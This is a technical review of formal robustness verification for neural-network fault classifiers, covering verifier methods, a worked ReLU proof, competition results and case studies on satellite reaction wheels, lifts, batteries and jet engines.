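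Tests provide some assurance. If 3,000 random disturbances leave a grade unchanged, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such disturbances would change it. This holds only if disturbances in service follow the same distribution as those in the test. Independent noise in thousands of readings will almost never combine into the worst case, but a sensor with a scale error shifts every reading in the same direction in every window. The case for proof is therefore stronger for systematic disturbances than for random ones.

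### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a trained network and a property, then proves the property, finds a counterexample, or reports that the result is unknown. A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time.

The properties have the form "for every input x that satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". The verifier searches for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. Amir and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output should stay below 25 for all non-negative inputs. The verifier searches for an output of 25 or more and finds that the inputs 1 and 3 produce 26.

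For local robustness, P describes the perturbation set, and Q requires the original grade to keep the highest score. The margin over another grade is the original grade's score minus that grade's score, so the classifier is robust if every margin stays positive throughout the set. Each reaction-wheel network chooses among four grades, so a proof takes three searches, one for each other grade. Longuet and colleagues report that each search in Marabou involves only 13 constraints on 60 variables.

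If the network were linear, finding the smallest margin would be trivial. It would lie at a corner of the perturbation set, and the signs of the weights would determine which corner. But each ReLU unit can be on or off, and the margin is linear only while no unit switches. An exact verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases for each unit. Either the unit's input is at least zero and its output equals the input, or the input is at most zero and the output is zero. Once the verifier has chosen a case for every unit, only linear constraints remain, and standard software can solve those quickly.

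Marabou organizes this search using satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). It assumes a case, checks whether the linear constraints can all hold, and backtracks if they can't. One early contradiction can rule out many combinations at once. Most verifiers also calculate bounds on the margin, which can settle a question with few or no splits.

### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2. Both sensors read 0.5, and each may be off by up to 0.1, so both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6]. The network has two hidden units:

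h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

margin = h2 − 2h1

With both inputs at 0.5, h1 is 0, h2 is 0.5 and the margin is 0.5. The grade is robust if the margin stays above zero for every pair of inputs in the square.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2. The expression x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h2. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1.

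The negative lower bound leaves open whether the margin can be negative, because it combines values of h1 and h2 that no single input can produce. The unit h2 reaches 0.3 only when both inputs are 0.4, while h1 reaches 0.2 only when x1 is 0.6 and x2 is 0.4. Interval bounds do not account for the two units sharing their inputs.

Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 solves the problem. (The other unit needs no split, because its input is always positive.)

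- If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 = 0 and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.3.
- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5 − 2(x1 − x2) = −x1 + 3x2 − 0.5. It is smallest when x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, where it equals 0.1.

The true minimum is 0.1, so the grade is robust on the whole square.

Repeating the calculation for other error sizes shows how much sensor error the grade can withstand. If each sensor may be off by ε, the true minimum is 0.5 − 4ε, so the grade is robust as long as ε is below 0.125. Interval bounds give a lower bound of only 0.5 − 6ε, so they can prove robustness only when ε is below about 0.083.

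With ε = 0.13, the point x1 = 0.63, x2 = 0.37 is a counterexample, with a margin of −0.02. The counterexamples fill a small triangle in one corner of the square, about a thousandth of its area. A thousand random tests would miss this triangle more than a third of the time. A search that follows the slope of the margin downhill would find it quickly, so many verifiers run such a search before attempting a proof.

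### Linear bounds, and branch and bound

Linear bounds are tighter than intervals because they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. On a graph, ReLU is a bent line. If its input z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the straight line from one end of the bend to the other lies on or above it everywhere, so

h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1

Putting this into the margin gives

margin ≥ (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 2(0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1) = 2x2 − 0.7

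The terms in x1 cancel, and since x2 is at least 0.4, the margin is at least 0.1. The linear bound proves robustness here without a split.

The linear bound can be too loose to prove robustness. This happens if we add a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and let the margin be h2 − 2h1 − 2h3. The straight lines allow h1 and h3 to add up to 0.2 when x1 equals x2, although both units are then zero, so the linear bound falls to −0.1. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 turns off either h1 or h3 in each case and again gives the true minimum of 0.1.

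| Method | Lower bound, two units | Lower bound, three units |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A branch-and-bound verifier first calculates a bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem, either into the on and off cases of a unit that could be either, or into smaller ranges of an input, and calculates a bound for each part. It discards every part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain or it finds a counterexample. Because a ReLU network has finitely many units to split, the procedure must end, at least in exact arithmetic.

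α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the University of Illinois and several partners, works this way. A unit that raises the margin needs a line below the bend instead of above it, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. The α in the name stands for these slopes, which the software adjusts to get the best bound. The β stands for numbers that carry the conditions from earlier splits into the bounds. Graphics processors can calculate the bounds for many parts at once.

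The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) shows how much splitting contributes. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then calculated linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (46%). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94%.

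### Why the problem is hard, and when it is easy

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the network. A method that was fast in all cases would also make it possible to solve thousands of other problems quickly that computer scientists consider intractable.

Two facts establish this. A counterexample is easy to check given the on-off pattern of the units, because only a linear problem remains. And verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three parts, such as "A or B or not C". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) then outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds, and a network can add up such outputs for all clauses. A second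 sum adds up ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) for every variable. For A between 0 and 1, this term is zero only if A is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes both sums zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that could always find such inputs quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly. VNN-COMP uses networks of this kind to test verifiers for bugs, because the right answers are known in advance.

The exponential growth in cases is still manageable for small fault classifiers. The ten units in a reaction-wheel network have 1,024 possible on-off patterns, and a computer could solve the linear problem for every one. Longuet and colleagues chose Marabou partly because it always reaches an answer on networks of this size. A small perturbation set can reduce the number of cases further, because fewer units can switch within it. In the worked example, h2 was always on, so only h1 needed a split. If seven of the ten units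 in a reaction-wheel network cannot switch within the perturbation set, eight cases remain.

The difficulty of verifying a network often depends more on how many of its units can switch than on its size. One VNN-COMP benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more such units, which makes them harder to verify.

The number of inputs that can vary also affects how hard verification is. To check that stronger fires never lower the detector's confidence, Refaeli and colleagues put an extra layer in front of the network that turns a single number, the fire's intensity, into the corresponding image. The perturbation set then becomes a line segment, which crosses comparatively few on-off patterns, and verifiers answered every query in less than five minutes. Blur was much harder to verify. It involves four numbers (two for the fire's position, one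 for the blur's width and one for the intensity) and needs a second neural network to imitate the sensor's optics.

### What verifiers can handle

The VNN-COMP competition gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,575 solved problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026 with 3,164, but the main track had grown from 16 sets of problems to 24, so the totals do not measure progress. In both years, the organizers found that the best verifiers used linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Marabou did not compete in either year.

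The 2026 results for α,β-CROWN show where the difficulty lies:

| Problem set | Networks | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected, 300 units | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | Convolutional, 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 400 to 800 in a window, 2 to 16 disturbed for robustness | 62 of 62 |
| Image generation | Convolutional and transformer, up to 68 million parameters | 5 | 20 of 21 |
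| Small photographs in 100 classes | Residual convolutional, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Images, networks trained for verification | Convolutional | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |

Verifiers have improved considerably on the collision-avoidance networks. When researchers first verified these networks, the problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

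The networks for aircraft components are closest to fault diagnosis, since they take a window of sensor readings and estimate how long a component will last. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17. However, the robustness problems disturb only 2 to 16 readings, while noise in service affects every reading.

A verifier that scores 94% might succeed on a smaller share of the networks in industry, because entrants vote on which sets count towards the main track and can tune their verifiers to the benchmarks. But the organizers of the photograph set left out the cases that simple linear bounds could prove, so α,β-CROWN would probably do better than 80% on an unfiltered sample.

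Verifiers can readily handle convolutional networks of moderate size, because a convolution is a linear operation that they treat like any other layer. Fink and colleagues put the limit for combined methods at tens of thousands of ReLU units.

Transformers are harder to verify. They multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they use smooth functions that no finite number of splits can make linear. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of undisturbed images correctly. Their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The much larger transformers in the image-generation set were manageable because only five inputs could vary. Interest in the vision transformers is growing, as fewer than half of the entrants voted to include them in the main track in 2025, but at least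 half did in 2026.

Recurrent networks such as LSTMs are also harder to verify, according to Fink and colleagues, because of their internal loops. A program can unroll the loop, but a window of 1,000 readings then becomes a chain of 1,000 steps, and the bounds loosen at every step. Several entrants support recurrent networks, but neither competition's overview of its benchmarks lists one, or a Mamba network, the type that performed best in the bearing study by Chen and colleagues. Supporters of proof therefore have the least evidence for the networks that process long time series most naturally.

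A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the 2026 main track, the organizers counted 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They found no errors in the answers from Vibecheck, which came second and was built in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. But the organizers can catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample or the answer is known beforehand. They eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

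### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. The simplest approach is adversarial training, which searches the perturbation set at each training step for the version of the example that the network handles worst, then trains on that version. This usually makes the network more robust, but its robustness isn't necessarily easier to prove, because the bounds may still be loose.

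Training with interval bounds addresses this directly. The software calculates intervals for the scores over the whole perturbation set, then assumes the worst: the right grade gets its lowest possible score and every other grade its highest. The training objective mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for these worst-case scores:

L = (1 − κ) · loss(actual scores) + κ · loss(worst-case scores)

Here κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case counts. Raising it makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

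In the worked example, such training might reduce the weight of h1 from 2 to 1.4. The interval bound would rise from −0.1 to 0.3 − 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.02, enough for a proof without splits, and the true minimum would rise from 0.1 to 0.22. But the lower weight would also make the network less sensitive to a difference between the two sensors, which may be an early sign of a fault.

Set-based training, developed at the Technical University of Munich, tracks the set of perturbed inputs through the network using a shape more flexible than a box, and trains the network to keep the resulting set of scores small. Other methods combine adversarial training with interval bounds.

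None of these methods guarantees robustness. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers nine image classifiers, of which three were trained in the ordinary way, three with interval bounds and three with set-based training. The best verifiers proved robustness in only 25 of 180 cases and found counterexamples in 127.

For the set of networks trained for verification, Ladner and colleagues also report how much robustness reduces accuracy. They distinguish standard accuracy, measured on undisturbed images, from certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the perturbation sets let every colour value change by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

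| Network | Largest change | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal width | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Normal width | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8 steps | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The wide network may look less robust to changes of up to 2 steps only because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. If the network were robust on all of those images, its certified accuracy would be almost 75%, against at most 73% for the normal network. A developer who picks the network with the higher certified accuracy may be picking the one that is easier to verify rather than the one that is more robust.

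### Are verifiable networks too weak to be useful?

One objection is that only small or specially trained networks can be verified, and that these are too inaccurate to be worth verifying, since a robust grade is no use if it is wrong.

For photographs, the objection is largely right. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For most uses, it isn't worth losing more than ten percentage points of accuracy to prove robustness for two-thirds of the images against changes that people can hardly see.

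Fault diagnosis is different, because good preprocessing can make the network's task much simpler. The tiny reaction-wheel network for fault C made almost no errors, even with ordinary training. The one for fault D often confused levels 2 and 3. A larger network might do better, but Longuet and colleagues report no comparison. The levels may overlap in the histograms, in which case no network could separate them.

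Bearings are an intermediate case, since their classifiers usually take raw vibration signals. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the choice of network seemed to matter little, but on the Paderborn data the simple convolutional network made twice as many errors as the best Mamba network. Whether a proof is worth those extra errors depends on how often noise would otherwise change a grade in service, and how serious those changes would be compared with the errors.

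The objection does not rule out proving that fault classifiers are robust. But a proof about the network alone leaves out the preprocessing, so it covers less of the classifier when preprocessing does more of the computation.

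## What verification has shown about fault classifiers

Most of the reaction-wheel classifier's computation happens in preprocessing code written in Python. Longuet and colleagues found no tool that could work out every histogram this code might produce from a disturbed signal, so they ran disturbed signals through it and used Marabou only on the two small networks that grade faults C and D. They did not verify the thresholds that grade faults A and B.

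### Six ways to disturb the signal

The researchers chose six disturbances after talking to engineers who know this kind of data. Each has a strength, ε.

| Disturbance | What it does to the time series |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation ε to each reading |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random number between −ε and ε, all equally likely |
| Poisson noise | Adds ε times a random count (0, 1, 2 and so on) that averages 1 |
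| Linear trend | Adds an error that grows steadily at rate ε, like the drift of an ageing sensor |
| Amplitude scaling | Changes the size of every reading by the fraction ε |
| Missing data | Deletes a random share ε of the readings, as a communication fault might |

For the three kinds of noise, ε is a fraction of the channel's amplitude, so ε = 0.01 means noise scaled to 1% of the amplitude of the spin rate or friction torque.

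The same ε can do very different amounts of damage depending on the disturbance. To compare them, Longuet and colleagues used the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of s / power of (s − p))

Here s is the original series, p is the disturbed one, and power is the average of the squared readings. The SNR is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a cleaner signal. Changing the amplitude by 1% creates a 1% error in every reading, so the signal has 10,000 times the power of the error and the SNR is 40 dB. A 2% change gives 34 dB, and a 10% change gives 20 dB. Missing data has no SNR, because the error can't be calculated where there is no reading.

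The tests started at a disturbance strength of 0.001. They stopped at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB for amplitude scaling and 35 dB for the other disturbances with an SNR, because the classifier always lost its robustness at lower ratios. At 35 dB, the typical error is only about 1.8% of the typical reading. For missing data, the researchers deleted between 0.1% and 50% of the readings.

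### The envelope around ten histograms

For each series and each disturbance, the researchers made ten disturbed copies and ran them through the preprocessing, which gave ten histograms. They recorded the lowest and highest value in each bin. The envelope is the set of all histograms that stay between those limits in every bin. A linear trend or a change of amplitude is not random, so for these they varied the strength from copy to copy, for instance from half of ε to ε.

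For example, one noisy copy might put 50%, 30% and 20% of the jumps in a histogram's three bins, and another might put 40%, 45% and 15%. An envelope built from only these two copies allows 40 to 50% in the first bin, 30 to 45% in the second and 15 to 20% in the third. It includes the histogram 50%, 45%, 20%, which no signal could produce because the shares add up to 115%. The next noisy copy might well produce 52%, 30%, 18%, which the envelope leaves out.

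As Longuet and colleagues acknowledge, the envelope therefore leaves out some histograms that a disturbed signal could produce and includes some that it could not. Marabou's results are thus proofs about the network but only estimates about the classifier. If Marabou proves that the whole envelope gets one grade, a disturbed signal could still produce a histogram outside it and get a different grade. If Marabou finds a counterexample, there may be no signal that produces it.

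The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well ten copies represent the rest. When the researchers used 100 copies instead, the envelope became only about 2% wider, while the computation took about nine times as long. If the bin values followed a bell curve, using ten times as many copies would widen their range by about 60%, so most copies must produce nearly the same few histograms. In general, though, ten copies give 95% confidence only that the range for a given bin covers about 61% of future copies.

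A larger sample can support a much stronger claim. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier from Vanderbilt University with a statistical mode for networks too large for a proof. They needed 9,230 samples for each property to be 99.9% confident that their estimated set covered 99.9% of a network's outputs. Even this guarantee applies to disturbances drawn at random, not to the worst one possible.

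Once the envelope is ready, Marabou runs three searches for each series. For a C1 series, it searches the envelope for a histogram that the network grades as C2, then C3, then "no C". If none of the searches finds one, the network is robust on that envelope. In one example, Longuet and colleagues added Gaussian noise at 0.5% of the amplitude to a C1 series, and Marabou found a histogram in the envelope that the network grades as C2. If a real signal produced that histogram, the ground station would receive a warning one level too urgent.

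### Which disturbances changed the grade

The researchers ran these queries on the correctly graded series with faults C and D, and on 300 series each for "no C" and "no D". The "no C" sample also included series with fault D and milder cases of fault A, since the network for fault C receives those too. For each grade, they report the share of correctly graded series that Marabou proved robust. This share excludes series the classifier misgraded. The classifier grades 79.7% of D2 series correctly, so if 90% of those were robust, only about 72% of all D2 series would be both correctly graded and robust.

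Poisson noise was the worst of the three kinds of noise and uniform noise the mildest, even at similar SNRs, possibly because their values are distributed differently. Uniform noise never exceeds ε, but Gaussian noise will exceed it by a lot in a few of tens of thousands of readings. Poisson noise also has large values, and because it averages 1 instead of 0, it shifts the whole signal unless the software subtracts the average.

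Missing data made little difference to most grades, even when half of the readings were gone. This fits the way the preprocessing works, because a window has around 80,000 readings and about 26 jumps, which leaves roughly 3,000 readings between consecutive jumps. Half of those are still plenty for estimating a friction coefficient.

Slow drift also did little harm in the tested range, probably because the histograms record the difference in friction between neighbouring intervals, and a slow drift changes both intervals by nearly the same amount. This result does not extend to fault A, which the classifier recognizes from the average dry friction. Drift could raise that average, and the verification did not cover the threshold applied to it.

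Changes in amplitude were more troublesome, and scaling the signal by more than 2% strongly affected the grades. Scaling changes every jump in friction by the same percentage, and the size of the jumps helps to determine the urgency level. Even a 2% change can push a jump across the edge of a bin, which moves its whole share to the next bin. The networks are not unusually sensitive to scaling in terms of SNR, since a 2% change corresponds to 34 dB, and noise that strong already made them fail every time. But a scale error is a plausible fault in practice, because the software calculates friction from the motor current, and a wrong conversion factor would affect every window.

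The results were better when the network only had to report a fault, whatever its level. They could not have been worse, since any histogram that turns a fault into "no fault" also changes the grade. The improvement was largest for amplitude scaling, which mostly moves faults from one level to another. An operator could therefore trust the alarm under disturbances that make the level unreliable.

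When scaling did change the answer, the networks were more likely to miss a fault, which is the more serious error, than to report one that was not there. Strong Gaussian and Poisson noise also made missed faults more likely. Under the strongest Poisson noise, for up to 100% of the faulty series, Marabou found an input within the envelope that the network classified as fault-free. The whole classifier may miss somewhat fewer faults, because a later module might still raise an alarm, though with the wrong fault class.

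### Regions where the grade is certain

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to one series. Longuet and colleagues also looked for larger regions, defined by a few simple conditions, in which every histogram gets the same grade. They wanted each region to include most of the histograms in their data for that grade.

They first set an upper limit for each bin, high enough to include every correctly graded histogram of that grade. The limits for different grades overlapped too much, so they added a condition on the weighted sum, which is the total of each bin's value multiplied by the bin's number. A histogram with 50% in bin 1, 30% in bin 2 and 20% in bin 3 has a weighted sum of 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7. Larger jumps fall into higher bins and raise the sum. For "no C" they also had to limit the averages over every three and every four neighbouring bins.

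| Grade | Weighted sum | Other conditions | Histograms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No C | 0.51 to 1 | Bin limits, averages over 3 and 4 bins | 4 (1.3%) |
| C1 | 1.32 to 1.83 | Bin limits | 30 (11%) |
| C3 | 2.56 to 4.29 | Bin limits | None |

Marabou proved that the network gives the stated grade everywhere in these three regions. The proofs do not depend on ten sampled copies. If a signal's histogram lies in the C3 region, the network will grade it C3, no matter how the signal was disturbed. With a little arithmetic, the onboard software could check whether each window's histogram lies in that region.

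Engineers can read the conditions and judge whether they make physical sense, which they cannot do with a list of weights. Checking the conditions would give the satellite no new information about the grade, since it could run the network instead. The guarantee also does not cover the wheel itself. If the preprocessing assigns jumps to the wrong histogram, the result may fall in the C3 region even though the wheel has a different fault.

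The researchers found no such region for C2 or for any level of fault D. C2's histograms overlap with those of the grades on either side. The network still grades 98% of C2 series correctly, so high accuracy does not mean that a simple rule describes what the network does. The failure for fault D is less surprising, because the classifier makes the most errors on this fault's levels and often confuses D2 with D3. Smaller regions certainly exist for these grades, because every envelope that Marabou proved robust is one. But so far the method works best for the grades that already had few errors.

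### Fault type and severity in a lift

Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina had verified networks for lifts a year earlier, in *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks* (2024). Siemens simulated a lift with a worn pulley, damaged bearings or sliding, each at varying severity. Engineers at the motor maker WEG then reduced each journey between two floors to 187 features. The data set has 2,517 journeys, of which 1,585 involve sliding, 820 bearing damage and only 112 pulley wear. Every journey belongs to one of these three classes, so the network that identifies the fault has no "normal" output.

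A separate network estimates severity as a performance index between 0 and 1, which measures how far the lift's behaviour departs from normal. The researchers trained three sizes of each network, all with two hidden layers. The networks for fault type were right 89 to 97% of the time. This range may not mean much, because balancing the classes may have left the test set small. If the researchers used a fifth of the 112 pulley journeys and the same number from each other class, the test set had about 66 journeys, and the difference between 89% and 97% is about five journeys.

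Guidotti and colleagues then let every feature vary by up to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and used their verifier, pyNeVer, to check whether a network's answer could change. In their results tables, TRUE means that the answer could change, so the network is not robust. The tables list TRUE for all nine queries about severity. For fault type, they list FALSE for all three networks at 0.001 and TRUE for all three at 0.1.

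The researchers asked whether any disturbed input changes class, rather than whether every one keeps its class, so TRUE means that the verifier could not rule out a change. Only this reading fits their text, which reports that pyNeVer could not ensure the safety of any severity network but did certify the networks for fault type at several disturbance sizes. Taking TRUE to mean robust would also imply that a network is robust to disturbances of up to 0.1 but not to those of up to 0.001, which is impossible because the larger set includes the smaller one.

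Read this way, the results for fault type are:

| Units in the hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 0.001 | Up to 0.01 | Up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 16 | 92% | Robust | Robust | Not established |
| 64 and 32 | 89% | Robust | Not established | Not established |
| 128 and 64 | 97% | Robust | Robust | Not established |

The evidence shows only that the property was not established. Guidotti and colleagues write that pyNeVer found data points that violate it, but they ran the tool in an over-approximating mode, which calculates a set of outputs larger than the true one. Proofs in this mode are valid, but it can raise false alarms, as interval bounds did in the worked example with two sensors. An exact verifier could settle the open cases and should be able to handle networks of this size. Each of the lift queries took less than half a minute on a laptop.

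The test for the severity networks was also unusually strict. All 187 inputs could change at once, but the output could change by at most twice as much as each input. When inputs varied by 0.001, the limit was 0.002. The networks' typical error on the test set was about 0.08 to 0.12, or 40 to 60 times that limit. If a severity estimate is usually off by 0.1, noise that might move it by 0.003 hardly makes it less useful. Failing the test would matter more at the largest disturbance, where the limit was 0.2.

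The certificates for fault type are also narrow. The tables list one result for each network and disturbance size, so each certificate appears to cover only disturbances around the data from a single journey. As with the histograms, the disturbances apply to calculated features rather than sensor readings. Features from the same signal cannot all vary independently, so some of the combinations that pyNeVer checked could never occur.

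### Batteries and turbines

Other researchers have verified networks that take in the time series directly. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) used an earlier version of the Vanderbilt verifier on two networks that output a number instead of a grade. One estimates the charge left in a lithium-ion battery, and the other estimates the remaining life of a jet engine.

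The method represents all disturbed versions of a signal as a star set:

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, with linear limits on the α's

The centre c is the original signal, each v is a direction in which it can change, and the α's determine how far. If two sensors each read 0.5 and may be off by up to 0.1, then c = (0.5, 0.5), v₁ = (0.1, 0), v₂ = (0, 0.1), and both α's lie between −1 and 1. A linear layer turns a star into another star with the same α's. For example, the difference between the two readings becomes 0.1α₁ − 0.1α₂, and their sum becomes 1 + 0.1α₁ + 0.1α₂. The shared α's preserve the information that both results depend on the same sensors, which interval bounds lose.

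Pal and colleagues enclose the result in a slightly larger star when a ReLU unit could be on or off, so their method is sound but not complete, like the one in the lift study.

The battery network takes five channels over 30 time steps. Pal and colleagues tested 100 consecutive sequences and required the estimate to stay within 5% of the true charge. With noise of up to 10% in a single channel, they proved this for all 100. With noise in all five channels, they proved it for all 100 at 1% noise, but for none at 2.5%. The change was more gradual than these counts suggest, because about 74% of the calculated output range still lay within the limits at 2.5% noise, and 36% did at 5%.

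For one channel, disturbing only the last time step gave the same percentages as disturbing all 30, and took 0.7 seconds per sequence instead of 21. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last reading influences this network's output the most. If so, a developer could save most of the computing time by testing disturbances of the last reading first, although the saving would depend on the network.

The engine network did much worse. Pal and colleagues required its estimate to stay within 10 of the true remaining life, and they could prove this for only 13 of the 100 sequences even at the lowest noise level. But they point out that the network often misjudged the engine's life without any noise, so most of these failures probably reflect poor accuracy. When they disturbed one channel at every time step, the figure fell from 13 to 8 as the noise increased, which gives a better idea of the effect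 of noise. Limits around the true value suit an operator, who wants the estimate to be right, but a developer can't tell from them whether to work on accuracy or robustness. The researchers gave up on disturbing all 17 channels at all time steps because it required too much computation.

Newer verifiers are much faster, at least on smaller disturbances. The VNN-COMP networks for aircraft components, from Collins Aerospace, also estimate remaining life. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of properties for these networks. Robustness properties cover changes of 5 to 40% in a few readings. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when the input shifts by 5 to 20%. The rest require the estimate to fall within a certain range whenever the readings fall within theirs.

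Tumlin and colleagues ran the current Vanderbilt verifier on 62 of these properties, taking an average of 0.29 seconds each. It proved 10, reported 47 as violated and left 5 undecided. A commercial verifier from MathWorks got the same counts. The 2026 competition results, however, were 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The two sets of properties may differ, because a script generates many of them from randomly chosen test data. If they are the same, one of the results must be wrong, and the competition's figures are more reliable because the organizers checked every counterexample by running the network on it.

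Verifiers found inputs that violate some of the properties. A monotonicity violation can worry a maintenance planner more than a robustness violation, because it means the estimated life can go up while the readings get worse.

*Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, 2024) extends star-set verification to LSTMs that classify sounds, including spoken Japanese vowels. LSTMs are recurrent networks, a type neglected in the competition benchmarks. Sound recordings have much in common with vibration signals, so the same approach might work for classifiers of bearing faults.

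### Repairing a detector, and attacking one

When a verifier finds a weakness, the usual response is to retrain the network, which may not fix the problem. In *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection* (2022), Böing, Klüttermann and Müller proposed a repair that needs no retraining. Their detector is an ensemble of many small networks, each using only some of the input features. Each network learns to output a fixed value for normal data, and the anomaly score is the root mean square of the networks' deviations from that value.

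A verifier calculates the largest deviation that each small network can reach within the perturbation set. Combining these worst cases gives an upper bound on the ensemble's score. If the bound exceeds the alarm threshold, the software removes the network with the largest worst case and recalculates the bound. Suppose three networks have worst cases of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.15. The bound is about 0.24, so robustness is unproven. Removing the third network lowers the bound to 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

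Böing and colleagues tried this on an ensemble of 1,000 networks that detects anomalous images of handwritten digits. They had to remove 144 networks to make the ensemble robust around one image, but it still detected anomalies almost as well. They could have removed more than half the networks before it got much worse. Verification time grows only in proportion to the number of networks, and a developer can check them in parallel.

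The idea would suit machines with many sensors, but Böing and colleagues tested it on images and tables of data, not on graded faults. Their definition of robustness covers only normal inputs, so it rules out false alarms caused by small disturbances but not disturbances that hide a fault. Removing the networks that react most strongly could also make the detector less sensitive, so a developer would have to check separately that it still catches the faults that matter.

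In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) attacked three neural networks that diagnose faults in process plants and tested defences, rather than trying to prove the networks robust. They used data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers commonly use to compare methods of fault diagnosis. Developers can study the input that made an attack succeed, but a failed attack does not show that a better one would also fail.

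## The case for realistic stress tests and monitoring in service

Other engineers think a developer should first find out how a model copes with the faults that sensors actually develop. *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, by Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, Siemens and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sets out this position. The card is a short standard form on which a developer records how a model for industrial time series performs under realistic stress and what the operator should monitor.

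Windmann and colleagues argue that worst-case guarantees do not apply broadly to typical industrial models and often leave open which real disturbances a model can tolerate. A plant engineer may know that a sensor drifts by 2% a year or drops out for ten minutes at a time. A proof that covers changes of up to 0.001 in each of a lift's 187 features does not show whether the model can tolerate either problem. They also give little weight to adversarial attacks, because such precisely chosen disturbances rarely occur in practice. *Quantifying Robustness* (2025), a forerunner of the card, also attributes the limited industrial relevance of both proofs and attacks to unrealistic assumptions.

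The first argument is weaker for networks as small as those in the reaction-wheel classifier, because a verifier can handle them easily. The second is partly about the choice of perturbation set, since a proof can also cover drift or missing readings.

### Filling in the card

The developer starts by dividing the data into training, validation and test sets. A random division is misleading for time series, because neighbouring windows are often nearly identical. Windmann and colleagues recommend taking the test data from a later period than the training data, or from different groups, such as production batches. For a fault classifier, the natural group is the machine. They also recommend leaving out the data on either side of each boundary, so that one slow fluctuation does not extend into both sets.

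Next, the developer declares the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. The simplest version is an acceptable range for each sensor. This can miss unusual combinations, such as a high speed at a low temperature when the training data contain both but never together. A density estimate, which describes how common different combinations of readings are in the training data, can catch some of these.

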